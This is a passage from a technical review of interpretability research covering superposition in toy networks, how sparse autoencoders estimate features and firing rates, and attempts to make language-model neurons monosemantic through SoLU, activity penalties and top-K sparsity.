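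At intermediate values of p, such as 0.01, many neurons had one primary feature with a large weight and several secondary features with smaller ones. Such a neuron's strongest activations come almost entirely from its primary feature, while its weaker activations come from a mix of features. Suppose a neuron has a weight of 1 from its primary feature and 0.2 from each of ten secondary features, and each feature is present on 1 percent of inputs with a strength drawn uniformly from 0 to 1. The neuron's activation is above zero on about 10 percent of inputs. Nearly all of its activations above 0.4 involve the primary feature, but only about 4 percent of the weaker ones do. If only activations above 0.4 counted as firing, the measured firing rate would be 0.6 percent and the neuron would look monosemantic. Elhage and colleagues note that many neurons in language models show a similar pattern.

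### Rarer features and less selective neurons

In both networks, rarer features made neurons more polysemantic. When people expect sparsity to make neurons less polysemantic, as they often do, they are considering a different change, in which the data stays the same but fewer neurons are active. In these toy networks, making fewer neurons active, for instance with a penalty on neuron activity, removes superposition but raises the loss.

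When features become rarer, neurons can fire less often and still become less selective. In the ten-feature network at p = 0.5, each neuron serves one feature and fires on half of all inputs. At p = 0.04, each neuron serves four features and, by the formula for q, fires on at most 15 percent of inputs, compared with 4 percent for a neuron that serves only one. Judging the two trained networks by firing rate alone would therefore probably lead someone to mistake the second for the easier one to interpret.

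### How much sharing reduces the loss

Changing p changes the task, as Elhage and colleagues point out, so comparing the losses of networks trained at different values of p does not show how much sharing helps. A fair comparison keeps p fixed and measures how much lower a network's loss can be with sharing than without. In *Effects of sparsity and superposition on loss in simple autoencoders*, Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner (2026) prove bounds on this difference for networks of the form φ(WᵀWx), where φ raises each coordinate to an odd power. They assume that the features are independent and equally important, and that each is as likely to be negative as positive.

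They measure how far a network can reduce the loss below that of a network that always outputs zero. If φ cubes its input and the network has m dimensions, the greatest reduction is proportional to pm without sharing. With sharing and more than m³ features, it is proportional to pm³ once p is below about 1/m³. For ten dimensions, this is a hundredfold improvement, ignoring constants. For more common features, they prove an improvement by a factor of at least about p^(−2/3), again ignoring constants, which is 22 at p = 0.01 and about 5 at p = 0.1. If φ leaves its input unchanged, the network is linear and sharing brings no such improvement.

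The cube helps because it shrinks small overlaps far more than large values. It turns 0.1 into 0.001 and leaves 1 unchanged, so it suppresses interference somewhat as a ReLU with a negative bias does. Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner prove that the improvement is achievable by using the algebra of finite fields to construct about m³ directions whose overlaps are at most a constant divided by √m. They doubt that gradient descent, the usual training method, finds such structured solutions, so trained networks may gain less from sharing neurons than the theorem shows is possible.

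*Emergent phases of superposition* (Guo, Liu and Gore, 2026) examined trained standard ReLU networks with 10,000 equally important features, of which an average of 50 were present in each input. Narrow networks represented some features and ignored the rest, even though all the features were statistically identical. Wider networks represented more features, and those above a critical width represented all of them. Networks of every tested width represented more features than they had dimensions.

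The critical width grows roughly in proportion to E log(n/E), where n is the number of features and E is the average number present. Guo and colleagues derive this scaling, which has the same form as the compressed-sensing bound, from an approximation, and their experimental results match it. If every feature in their example became half as common, E would fall from 50 to 25 and the critical width would fall by about 43 percent, so a narrower network could represent all of them.

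The contrast between p and p² in the two-feature case also appears at this scale. Well below the critical width, most of the loss comes from features that the network ignores, and the loss grows in proportion to E. Well above it, the loss comes from interference and grows approximately with E². The change between the two is gradual, with the share of features represented rising continuously to 1, whereas the best solution for two features switches abruptly from one arrangement to another.

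*Spectral Superposition* (Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) explains why trained networks form such regular arrangements. It uses Elhage and colleagues' measure of feature dimensionality, which is the fraction of a dimension that a feature has to itself. This is 1 for a feature with a dedicated dimension and 1/2 for each member of an opposite pair. The sum over all features cannot exceed the number of dimensions. Ivanov and colleagues prove that if the sum reaches this limit, the features divide into groups that occupy perpendicular subspaces. Features then interfere only with others in their own group, and each group covers its subspace evenly.

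In 3,200 training runs with 1,024 features, the sum of the features' dimensionalities was close to the limit for values of p from 1 down to 0.01. The match was slightly worse for rare features, a few of which spread across several groups. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* reports a larger gap in its sparsest network, which had 160 features, 20 dimensions and p = 0.01. Each feature had a dimensionality of about 0.08, for a total of about 13, below the limit of 20. The theorem may therefore describe networks with moderately rare features better than networks with very rare ones.

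### Assumptions about features and loss

Experiments on toy networks start with a known list of features, which nobody has for a trained language model. Most of these experiments also assume that the features are independent and equally common.

A network represents more features when they all become rarer together, but it gives less space to a feature that is rarer than the others. Elhage and colleagues trained networks to store five features in two dimensions at p = 0.05, where the directions form a regular pentagon. When they made one feature rarer, the other directions moved toward it. When they made it rarer still, the network stopped representing it and arranged the remaining four as two opposite pairs. Guo and colleagues found that networks represent the most frequent features first, and that uneven frequencies increase the width needed to represent all the features. A real network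 may therefore not represent its rarest features.

Correlated features may not keep separate directions. In another experiment, Elhage and colleagues used three pairs of features. The two features in each pair always occurred together, but their strengths were independent. When the features were rare, all six had their own directions, with the members of each pair side by side. As the features became more common, each pair merged into one direction representing their sum.

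Rarity may matter partly because it changes the shape of a feature's distribution. Shi and colleagues describe a toy model with a quadratic activation, which Scherlis and colleagues analyzed in 2022. In that model, sharing neurons can be optimal only if the features' kurtosis is above 3, the value for a bell curve. For features with a mean of zero, kurtosis is the mean fourth power divided by the square of the mean square, so it is high when features are usually near zero and occasionally large. In the absolute-value network, the features' kurtosis is 1.8/p, which exceeds 3 when p is below 0.6. Common features could also have a kurtosis above 3 if their strengths are heavy-tailed.

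Squared error is a further assumption, since language models train on cross-entropy. Ivanitskiy and colleagues instead test only whether the right outputs are above zero. The directions and biases that pass this test in their proofs resemble those that networks learn when trained on squared error. Sharing neurons therefore also works under at least one other criterion, though their theorems do not cover whether training would produce it.

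Features can also share neurons for reasons unrelated to rarity. Shi and colleagues review experiments by Lecomte and colleagues on networks with enough neurons for each feature to have its own. Random initial weights can place several features on the same neuron at the start, and noise or an activity penalty during training can keep them there.

Elhage and colleagues mention one observation from a full-sized network that fits their account. In InceptionV1, an image classifier, the share of polysemantic neurons increases with depth. They suggest this is because later layers detect rarer features, such as floppy ears, which appear in fewer images than edges do. The explanation is plausible, but this observation doesn't test it, because later layers differ from earlier ones in many ways besides feature rarity.

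## How sparse autoencoders estimate features and their firing rates

To measure how often features occur in a trained language model, researchers first have to estimate what the features are. They most often use a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a wide network with one hidden layer that learns to rebuild another network's activations from a few active units. Its hidden units, called latents, are estimates of features. A latent's firing rate is the closest available substitute for a feature's firing rate, but it depends partly on choices researchers make when training the autoencoder.

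### The encoder and the decoder

An SAE takes in one activation vector x, such as the values of all the neurons in an MLP layer on one token. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, give the equations as

f = ReLU(W_e(x − b_d) + b_e)  
x̂ = W_d f + b_d

The first line is the encoder, which computes a value for each latent. The second is the decoder. Each latent has a direction, which is one column of W_d, and the decoder adds up these directions, each multiplied by its latent's value, to get x̂, an approximation of x. Training minimizes the average over many inputs of

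loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second, called an L1 penalty, is the total activation of the latents multiplied by λ. Bricken and colleagues fix the length of every decoder direction at 1. Otherwise, training could reduce the penalty by shrinking the latents' values and lengthening their directions to compensate.

The L1 penalty grows with the size of activations as well as their number, so it also makes the latents' values too small. Top-K autoencoders avoid this by limiting the number of active latents directly. The version in *Llama Scope* (2024) keeps the K largest latents after the ReLU, sets the rest to zero and is trained on reconstruction error alone. Two common variants are BatchTopK, which fixes the average number of active latents over a batch of inputs, and JumpReLU, in which a latent is active only above a learned threshold.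 In all of these designs, L0 is the number of latents active on an input.

### Two active neurons, one active latent

Suppose a layer has two neurons and represents three features, with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). When only the third feature is present, with strength 5, the activation vector is (3, 4), so both neurons are active.

A top-K autoencoder with K = 1 and no biases could have three latents whose encoder weights and decoder directions both equal the feature directions. For the vector (3, 4), the encoder's weighted sums are 3, 4 and 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 = 5. The autoencoder keeps only the 5, and the decoder returns 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3, 4), reconstructing the vector exactly with one active latent instead of two active neurons. If each feature is present on 1 percent of inputs and no two ever occur together, each neuron fires on 2 percent of inputs and each latent on 1 percent.

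A ReLU autoencoder with the same weights would leave all three latents active and return (6, 8), which is twice too large. It has to learn biases and different encoder weights to keep the first two latents at zero. The penalty favors this solution. Latents 1 and 2, with values 3 and 4, could also rebuild the vector exactly, but the penalty would be 7λ instead of 5λ. Bricken and colleagues found a related adjustment in a trained autoencoder, where three latents for similar inputs had similar decoder directions but encoder weights that pointed further apart.

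The vector (3, 4) would also result if the first feature were present with strength 3 and the second with strength 4, but the autoencoder would still report the third feature. If the features are independent and each is present on 1 percent of inputs, the third alone is about 100 times as likely as the first two together, so the third is a good guess. It is a worse guess when the first two often occur together.

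### The dictionaries of Bricken and colleagues

Bricken and colleagues turned to autoencoders after they trained networks to have few active neurons and found that the neurons were still polysemantic. They studied a transformer with a single MLP layer of 512 ReLU neurons and trained autoencoders on 8 billion of the layer's activation vectors. Each autoencoder learned a set of decoder directions, called a dictionary, and dictionary sizes ranged from 512 to 131,072 latents. They chose a simple encoder partly because a more powerful method might recover features that the transformer itself could not access.

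Most of their analysis covers a dictionary of 4,096 latents. One latent responds to Arabic script, which makes up 0.13 percent of the training tokens but 81 percent of the tokens on which the latent is active. No single neuron matches this latent. Its direction has sizable weights on 27 neurons, and the neuron most correlated with it responds to a mixture of non-English languages. Removing the latent's contribution made the transformer worse at predicting Arabic text. An autoencoder trained on a second transformer, which differed only in its random starting weights, had a latent whose activity correlated with this one's at 0.91.

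To compare typical latents with neurons, one of the researchers rated a mix of 162 latents and neurons without knowing which were which. The score combined confidence in an explanation, its specificity, and how well it fitted both the inputs and the effects on the transformer's predictions. The examples came from the whole range of activation strengths, not just the strongest. The median score was 12 out of 14 for latents and 0 for neurons, so the rater typically could not form a hypothesis about a neuron.

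Ratings from a single person who was also an author are weak evidence, but an automated test gave a similar result. Anthropic's model Claude wrote an explanation of each unit and used it to judge which next tokens the unit would make more likely. Claude was right 74 percent of the time for latents and 58 percent for neurons, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

To test whether latents are interpretable merely because text has structure, Bricken and colleagues shuffled the transformer's weights and trained an autoencoder on the resulting activations. Many of its latents responded to a single token, such as "file", and the others were hard to interpret. The more complex latents found in the original transformer therefore seem to depend on what it learned.

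The latents' firing rates were very low. Of the 4,096 latents, 168 never fired across 100 million tokens, and another 292 fired on fewer than one token in a million. The ratings exclude both groups. In another run, the firing rates formed two clusters, one around 1 in 100,000 and one around 1 in 10 million. Across the runs, almost all the latents in the upper cluster were interpretable, but almost none in the lower cluster were. Bricken and colleagues suspect that the lower cluster is a by-product of training the autoencoder, so a latent that almost never fires is not good evidence of an extremely rare feature.

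A replication by the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda, published with the paper, partly supports this suspicion. More than half of Nanda's latents fired on fewer than 1 in 10,000 tokens, and nearly all of these rare latents had the same encoder direction. On one input, 95 percent of the rare latents fired at once, so they were not sparse as a population there, even though each had high lifetime sparseness. But the shared direction also appeared in autoencoders with different random starts, so Nanda thought it reflected something real in the model, though he could not say what.

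### What a latent's firing rate measures

Researchers count a latent's firing rate in the same way as a neuron's, usually with a threshold of zero. The rate equals the feature's firing rate, p, if the latent fires exactly when the feature is present. Otherwise it depends on two kinds of error. Recall is the share of the feature's occurrences on which the latent fires, and precision is the share of the latent's firing that occurs when the feature is present. Both describe the inputs where latent and feature coincide, so

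latent firing rate × precision = p × recall  
latent firing rate = p × recall / precision

For the Arabic latent, p is 0.13 percent and precision is 81 percent. If it fired on every Arabic token, it would fire on 0.16 percent of all tokens; if it fired on half of them, 0.08 percent. At a recall of 81 percent, its firing rate would equal p, even though it would miss about a fifth of Arabic tokens and about a fifth of its firing would be on other text. The latent does miss some Arabic tokens, including some instances of the prefix "al-", where a different Arabic latent fires instead.

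Raising the threshold for counting a latent as active increases precision and reduces the firing rate. Only 25 percent of the Arabic latent's weakest activations are on Arabic script, compared with 98 percent of those above 5. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) gives 0.00001 as a typical threshold and warns that a count at that level may include many negligible activations. It proposes also counting the fewest latents that together account for a given share of the total activation.

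A firing rate also does not show whether the network uses the latent's direction. Shi and colleagues point out that a latent with a clear description may play no part in the network's computation. Researchers have to intervene to establish that it does play a part, as Bricken and colleagues did when they removed the Arabic latent's contribution.

### L0 is partly chosen

An autoencoder's average latent firing rate is its average L0 divided by its number of latents, because both averages count the same activations. In a top-K autoencoder, the researchers choose both numbers. *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) trained autoencoders with K = 64 on two language models. With 262,144 latents, K = 64 gives an average firing rate of 64/262,144, or 0.024 percent. This holds for any network and any text, as long as at least 64 latents have positive values on each input. Doubling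 the number of latents with K fixed would halve the rate without changing the network.

An L1 penalty sets L0 less directly, since the same λ can produce a different L0 on different activations. But researchers still choose λ, usually after comparing several values.

With the average number of active latents fixed, the number can still vary between inputs, and firing rates can vary between latents. This variation is more informative than the average. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) reports that, with a fixed average, some inputs activated a single latent and others more than 80. Some latents also fire far more often than the average latent. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) studies latents that fire on more than 10 percent of tokens and argues that they represent real features. Ten latents that each fire on half of all tokens would account for 5 of the 64 active latents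 on an average input.

### Feature splitting

In a wider dictionary, several latents usually cover what a single latent covered in a narrower one, a pattern called feature splitting. With 512 latents, Bricken and colleagues found one latent for base64, a way of writing binary data as letters and digits. With 4,096 they found three. One fired mostly on letters, another mostly on single digits, and the third on base64 strings that encode ordinary text, a distinction the researchers had not expected. With 16,384 latents, they found many more for base64.

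If a latent splits into m others that cover the same inputs and never fire together, their average firing rate is 1/m of the original. L0 doesn't change, since one latent is still active wherever the original was. Splitting can also reduce L0 if one specific latent replaces two general ones. For example, an autoencoder could describe the word "the" in a physics text with a single latent for "the" in physics instead of one for "the" and another for physics. Bricken and colleagues found more than a hundred latents in one dictionary that responded mainly to "the" in different contexts.

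Those narrow latents may be a side effect of the penalty, which favors descriptions with fewer active latents. Bricken and colleagues think the network itself probably makes some of these distinctions. They argue that separate signals for "the" and for physics would only add their effects on the prediction, whereas a combined feature can specifically favor nouns that follow "the" in physics text. Both explanations could be partly right. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025), which uses SAEs to measure superposition, also acknowledges that it is uncertain whether wider autoencoders discover features or create them. It presents its measure as an indicator of complexity, not a literal count of features.

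A measured firing rate can depend heavily on whether features are broad, such as "French", or narrow, such as "French noun". If "the" makes up 5 percent of tokens, a single latent for it fires on 5 percent of tokens, but if a hundred latents split those occurrences equally, each fires on 0.05 percent. The data alone do not determine which rate is right.

A related problem, feature absorption, can lower the firing rate of a general latent. Suppose the token "Canada" has both the features "country" and "Canada". A single latent could add both directions, so one fewer latent would need to be active. The "country" latent would then not fire on "Canada", and its firing rate would understate how often the network represents countries.

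### Attempts to measure feature sparsity

Some researchers have tried to estimate how many features are present on an input instead of relying on the L0 they chose. In an early test, Conjecture, an AI safety company, trained an autoencoder with an L1 penalty on artificial activations with known features. The autoencoder recovered the features only when λ, the weight of the penalty, was within a range of almost a factor of ten. When λ was too low, the reconstruction was good but the features were wrong, so researchers could not use reconstruction error to choose λ.

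Deng, Tao and Benton (2023), in *Measuring Feature Sparsity in Language Models*, looked for a measure that gives the true number of active features. Counting nonzero values overestimated it. One alternative divides the average sum of the values by the average largest value. For an input with three features of strength 1 and twenty stray values of 0.01, the count is 23 but this ratio is 3.2. Another version adds a penalty for the unexplained part of the activation. On artificial data, both measures were accurate up to about 20 active features and then leveled off.

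Token embeddings are the vectors that represent tokens before the first layer. For the embeddings of several small language models, the second measure gave values within its accurate range and far below the value for random Gaussian data. In four models from BERT, an older family of language models, activations were sparsest in the layers at the beginning and end. These results are evidence that a few features could describe an activation, at least in small models, but the estimate of how many are needed still assumes that activations are sparse sums of feature directions. Deng and colleagues also warn that their measures may fail when features greatly outnumber dimensions, because the activations then start to resemble Gaussian noise.

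In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) tested what happens when an autoencoder's L0 differs from the true average number of features present per input. Their toy data had 50 correlated features in 100 dimensions, with an average of 11 present per input. An autoencoder with L0 = 11 learned the features exactly. With L0 = 18, some latents mixed several features, and with L0 = 5, every latent did. Similarly, a language model's "French poetry" latent could include a negative component of "Harry Potter" because the two topics rarely occur together.

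Training favors this mixing because, when too few latents can be active, including parts of correlated features in each one improves the reconstruction. At L0 = 5, the mixed dictionary had a squared error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for an autoencoder with the correct feature directions. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso prove that when L0 is too low, the correct directions are not even a local minimum of the expected error, so an autoencoder that starts with them will move away from them during training.

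Mixed latents share components, so their decoder directions overlap more than they should. In the toy data, average overlap was lowest at the true L0, which suggested a way to find it without knowing the features. In autoencoders with 32,768 latents for two small language models, Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.2-1b, overlap rose sharply when L0 fell below about 200. The latents were also most useful for detecting labeled concepts at an L0 of around 200. Many published autoencoders have an L0 below 100, so their latents may be sparser and more mixed than the network's features.

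The estimate of 200 is rough. In one Gemma layer, overlap was almost equally low over a wide range of L0. In another, at L0 = 750, some latents seemed to become cleaner while others became more mixed, so a single L0 may not suit every latent. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend the method mainly for ruling out values that are clearly too low.

Even an exact count of active features would not give their average firing rate, which also depends on the total number of features. If 200 features are active on an average input, the average rate is 0.6 percent with 32,768 features and 0.02 percent with a million. Because of feature splitting, nobody knows which total to use.

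### Limits on recovery

The theoretical case for SAEs comes from compressed sensing. *From superposition to sparse codes* (Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues, 2025) argues that if a network represents its features linearly and the features are sparse enough, sparse coding can recover them, though not their order. But an SAE's encoder has only one layer, so it is weaker than the decoders used in the best compressed-sensing guarantees.

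*On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proves that autoencoders without biases generally fail to recover every feature unless the features are extremely rare. In one example, three features with strengths 0.5, 1.0 and 0.8 share two dimensions. The first has its own dimension, and the other two point in opposite directions along the second. The best autoencoder returns 0.5, 0.2 and 0, so it makes the strongest feature look weaker than the first and misses the third.

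This failure also changes firing rates. If two opposite features are independent, have equally distributed strengths and are each present with probability p, each latent fires only when its feature is present and the other is absent or weaker. Its rate is

p(1 − p) + p²/2 = p − p²/2

which is 37.5 percent when p is 50 percent, but 0.995 percent when p is 1 percent. For rare features, the error from a single opposing feature is negligible.

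In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested feature recovery on artificial data with 3,200 features in 100 dimensions, of which about 20 were present on an average input. They gave the autoencoders 3,200 latents and an L0 of 20, which matched the data. When all features were equally common, a top-K autoencoder found 99.9 percent of them. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and a hierarchical design called Matryoshka found almost none, but explained about 67 percent of the variance in the activations.

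In a more realistic version, feature firing rates ranged from about 3 in a million to 6 percent. The top-K autoencoder found 43 percent of the features and the other three found 7 to 9 percent, mainly the most common ones. The most common 8 percent of features account for 55 percent of all occurrences, and each occurs on at least 2.9 percent of inputs, so an autoencoder can explain much of the activation while missing most of the features. The average latent firing rate was also correct, at about 0.6 percent, but only because the researchers had set L0 and the number of latents to the true values.

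This test has 32 features per dimension, more than the roughly 22 that the compressed-sensing bound allows at this sparsity if the constant is 1. The top-K result shows that an autoencoder can still learn feature directions. It can do so because it learns them from many inputs, whereas the bound applies to identifying the features present on a single input.

Korznikov and colleagues then used language models to compare ordinary autoencoders with three partly random versions. The first had random decoder directions that stayed fixed during training. The second had fixed random encoder weights, and only its thresholds and decoder were trained. In the third, called "soft-frozen", decoder directions could change but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting points.

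On Gemma-2-2B, the soft-frozen version explained 79 percent of the variance, compared with 85 percent for ordinary autoencoders, and its latents scored 0.88 for interpretability, compared with 0.90. It did as well or better at editing facts, such as changing the model's answer about which country Paris is in without changing its other knowledge of Paris. High scores on these tests are therefore weak evidence that a latent's direction is a feature of the network. Korznikov and colleagues present this as a criticism of the tests, not a verdict on SAEs.

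The soft-frozen version is only partly random because its latents can turn toward features during training. In Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any given feature, but a latent that keeps a similarity of 0.8 with its starting direction can still reach a similarity of about 0.6 with that feature. The fully frozen versions did clearly worse, explaining about 60 percent of the variance. The frozen encoder is the better control for firing patterns, because with a frozen decoder the encoder can still learn when each latent should fire. Only about 30 percent of the frozen encoder's latents scored above 0.7 for interpretability. All versions were compared at the same L0 and with the same number of latents, so their average firing rates were equal and cannot distinguish learned latents from random ones.

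The firing rates of individual latents may be more informative, at least when training has determined the latents' directions. *Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching* (2026) uses latents to match mathematical statements written in different formal languages, giving more weight to latents that fire rarely. A learned dictionary with this weighting did better than a comparison of the original activations, but it had little or no advantage without the weighting. A random dictionary with the same width, sparsity and weighting did worse than the original activations on every task.

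## What happens when a network is made to use few neurons at a time

Researchers usually train a sparse autoencoder on a network's activations after the network is trained. They would not need the autoencoder if training the network itself to use few neurons at a time made each neuron represent a single feature. Each neuron would then fire as often as its feature occurred. Bricken and colleagues tried this first. They even trained networks with only one active neuron at a time, which rules out superposition, but individual neurons were still polysemantic. They explain why with a small calculation.

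### One neuron and four features

Suppose every input contains exactly one of four equally likely features, A, B, C and D, and each feature is followed by a different token. The network has one neuron, which is either on or off. The network predicts one set of probabilities for the next token when the neuron is on and another when it is off. Language models are trained to minimize cross-entropy, the average of −ln P, where P is the probability the model gave to the token that came next.

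If the neuron fires only on A, the network predicts A's token with certainty, and its loss on A is zero. On the other inputs, its best prediction gives each of the remaining three tokens a probability of 1/3, for a loss of ln 3. If the neuron fires on both A and B, the network has two tokens to choose between on every input, for a loss of ln 2.

neuron fires on A only: loss = (3/4) ln 3 ≈ 0.82  
neuron fires on A and B: loss = ln 2 ≈ 0.69

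The polysemantic neuron gives the lower loss, but without superposition, because the network cannot distinguish A from B. Shi and colleagues define features as being in superposition only if a stated decoder can still recover them.

The neuron lowers the loss by exactly the amount of information it carries about the feature. An on-off signal carries the most information when it is on half the time, so a neuron that fires on a quarter of inputs carries less than it could. If A occurred on half of all inputs and the other three on a sixth each, the best neuron would fire on A alone and be monosemantic.

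The result also depends on having too few neurons. With three neurons, one each for A, B and C, the loss is zero, because D is the only case in which all three are inactive.

| Neurons | Lowest loss with one feature per neuron | Lowest loss if neurons may serve several |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.82 | 0.69 |
| 2 | 0.35 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 |

Two shared neurons reach zero if one fires on A and B and the other on A and C, because each feature then produces a different on-off pattern. With three neurons, each feature can have its own, so sharing no longer helps, but it does no harm either.

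When features outnumber neurons, requiring exactly one neuron to fire on each input does not prevent features from sharing neurons. Suppose a network has 1,000 neurons and each input contains one of 10,000 equally likely features. If each neuron represents ten features, the loss is ln 10, or about 2.3. If 999 neurons represent one feature each and the last represents the other 9,001, the loss is about 8.2, not much better than the 9.2 of a network with no neurons. In the first arrangement, each neuron fires on only 0.1 percent of inputs but still represents ten features.

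Bricken and colleagues conclude that models trained on cross-entropy will generally represent many features ambiguously rather than a few clearly, and that changes to the architecture cannot make a language model fully monosemantic. Their conclusion assumes that a language model always has more features worth representing than neurons. This is plausible, since features such as "French" can be divided into ever finer ones, but the four-feature example does not establish it.

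The answer changes if the network trains on squared error, the squared differences between its predicted probabilities and the correct ones, which are 1 for the actual next token and 0 for the rest. The loss is then 0.5 whether the neuron fires on A alone or on both A and B. In general, a network that can sort F equally likely features into G groups has a squared error of 1 − G/F, whatever the sizes of the groups. If errors on A's token count double, firing on A alone gives a lower loss than firing on both, 0.5 against 0.625.

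Sparse autoencoders train on squared error, so Bricken and colleagues expect them to avoid this problem. Squared error removes the general advantage of merging features in a way that leaves the network unable to tell them apart. It does not prevent superposition, which still lowers the loss of toy networks trained on squared error when features are rare.

### Softmax linear units

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, had earlier tried a gentler kind of pressure. They replaced the activation function in the MLP layers of language models with

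SoLU(x) = x × softmax(x)

where x is the list of inputs to all the neurons. Softmax turns this list into positive shares that add up to 1, with the largest inputs taking most of the total, so strongly driven neurons suppress the others. For example, (4, 1, 4, 1) becomes approximately (2, 0, 2, 0). A feature concentrated on one neuron, such as (4, 0, 0, 0), passes through almost unchanged. A feature of the same length spread over four neurons, (2, 2, 2, 2), comes out as (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5), a quarter of its original length. Training therefore has a reason to align features with neurons.

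On its own, SoLU made models perform like ordinary models 30 to 50 percent smaller. To recover the lost performance, Elhage and colleagues followed the activation function with a LayerNorm, which rescales a vector to a standard size. With the LayerNorm, models of up to 50 billion parameters performed like ordinary models 0.95 to 1.05 times their size.

Some of the authors then judged 60 neurons from each SoLU model and 60 from its ordinary counterpart, at five model sizes, without knowing which were which. They spent a minute or two on each neuron and marked it as interpretable if a single rule explained at least 80 percent of its strongest activations. In models with 1 to 40 layers, about 35 percent of neurons were interpretable in the ordinary models and about 60 percent in the SoLU models. The gain was smaller in the largest model, with 64 layers, where the share rose from 33 to 42 percent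 with SoLU. A 16-layer model with the extra LayerNorm but without SoLU scored about halfway between the ordinary and SoLU models, so the competition between neurons may explain only part of the gain.

The LayerNorm may also let through features that SoLU was meant to suppress, because it gives the same output for a vector and a scaled-down copy of it. If the only features present are spread over many neurons, SoLU shrinks the whole vector and LayerNorm enlarges it again. Elhage and colleagues suspect that many features survive this way as small activations, which people miss when they look only at a neuron's strongest ones.

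In an informal, unblinded check, one researcher sorted about a thousand examples for a neuron that seemed to respond to "left" and "right". Among weak activations, examples unrelated to these words were much more common after the LayerNorm than before it. The performance results also fit the explanation that LayerNorm restores features spread across many neurons after SoLU suppresses them, since models did worse with SoLU alone and recovered when LayerNorm was added.

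In a note added after publication, Elhage and colleagues say they have become more pessimistic about judging neurons by their strongest activations. An activation function designed to favor large activations can make those activations easier to interpret without making the neuron monosemantic. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) report in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* that even in an ordinary Gemma model, neurons' strongest activations are about as interpretable as those of a learned sparse dictionary, and the difference appears only in a broader sample of activations. The rise from 35 to 60 percent is therefore good evidence that SoLU makes strong activations easier to interpret, but weak evidence that its neurons respond to fewer features.

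### Activity penalties and accidental sharing

An L1 penalty on neuron activity can remove superposition from a toy network, but it raises the loss. In *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models* (2022), too strong a penalty harmed performance on the task, while too weak a penalty left more polysemantic neurons. Networks trained without a penalty, but with biases initialized to be negative on average, were about as monosemantic as the best penalized network and had a lower loss. A negative bias keeps a neuron inactive until its input is large. These networks therefore had a good monosemantic solution without the penalty, and initialization affected whether training found it.

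Lecomte and colleagues (2024) showed in *What Causes Polysemanticity?* that a network's initial weights can also make features share neurons for no benefit, even when there are enough neurons for each feature to have its own. Their networks compute ReLU(WWᵀx) with an L1 penalty on the hidden layer, and each training input contains exactly one feature.

*Incidental polysemanticity*, an earlier report of the same work, explains how sharing arises. Each feature starts with small random weights on all the neurons. Training strengthens each weight in proportion to its size, while the penalty weakens all weights by the same amount. Large weights therefore grow and small ones disappear until the feature has only one neuron left, most often the one where its weight started largest.

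With m neurons, the chance that two given features start with their largest weights on the same neuron is 1/m. If the two weights have the same sign, the features interfere, and at least one of them loses the neuron. If they have opposite signs, one feature makes the neuron positive and the other makes it negative. The output ReLU separates the two, so the loss gives neither a reason to move. For n features, the expected number of shared neurons is

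n(n − 1)/2 × 1/m × 1/2 ≈ n²/(4m)

For 256 features, this gives 64 shared neurons in a layer of 256 and 4 in a layer of 4,096, and the experiments followed this trend. Reducing the expected number to one would take about 16,000 neurons. For 10,000 features, it would take 25 million neurons. Adding neurons removes any need for features to share them, but preventing accidental sharing this way takes far more neurons than there are features.

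Two properties of the model favor this result. Its hidden neurons can be negative, unlike ReLU neurons, and its training inputs never contain two features at once. A commenter on the post predicted that sharing would become much rarer, and perhaps vanish, if features sometimes appeared together. The reply was that the assumption that features never appear together matters but is fairly realistic, because most pairs of unrelated features seldom coincide. As a possible remedy for sharing, the post suggests replacing a shared neuron with two copies, halving their output weights, adding a little noise to their input weights and continuing training. Each copy might then specialize in one of the two features.

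### A language model with eight active neurons per layer

In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov and colleagues imposed a strict limit on a language model. They trained five-layer transformers on TinyStories, a collection of short children's stories written by GPT-4. Each MLP layer computes

MLP(x) = V_out TopK(ReLU(V_in x))

so only the K neurons with the largest activations contribute to the output. Their main model has 8,192 neurons in each layer and K = 8. The average neuron can therefore fire on at most 8/8,192 of tokens, or about 0.1 percent, whatever the neurons represent.

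Korznikov and colleagues tested whether the neurons are interpretable by having GPT-4o-mini describe a neuron from the passages that activate it most strongly. The model then used only that description to decide which of 20 other passages activate the neuron. Ten of them do, so guessing gives a score of 0.5. They averaged the scores of 100 random neurons from each of four networks.

| Network | Neurons per layer | Limit on active neurons | Score |
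|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow dense | 1 × 256 | none | 0.565 |
| Dense, with about the same loss as the sparse network | 4 × 256 | none | 0.605 |
| Dense, as wide as the sparse network | 32 × 256 | none | 0.667 |
| Sparse | 32 × 256 | 8 | 0.866 |

Widening the layer alone raises the score by about 0.10, and limiting the wide layer to eight active neurons raises it by another 0.20. The 95 percent confidence interval for the sparse network is 0.82 to 0.91, while the interval for the dense network of the same width ends at 0.72. This is much stronger evidence that sparsity can make neurons interpretable than the SoLU experiment provides, because the comparison holds width fixed and the test passages are not limited to those with the strongest activations.

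The test still gives weak activations little influence, because it selects active passages in proportion to how strongly they activate the neuron. Korznikov and colleagues also examined 20 random neurons by hand at several levels of activation and found a specific concept for each. One neuron fires when a story states its moral, as in "learned a lesson". Its weak activations, at about a tenth of the maximum, still fit this concept and include phrases such as "She learned that". Another fires on the colon or dash just before a story reveals something surprising, but its weak activations include unrelated uses of "that", "it" and "in" in ordinary sentences. Even with only eight active neurons, a neuron's weak activations may not have the same meaning as its strong ones.

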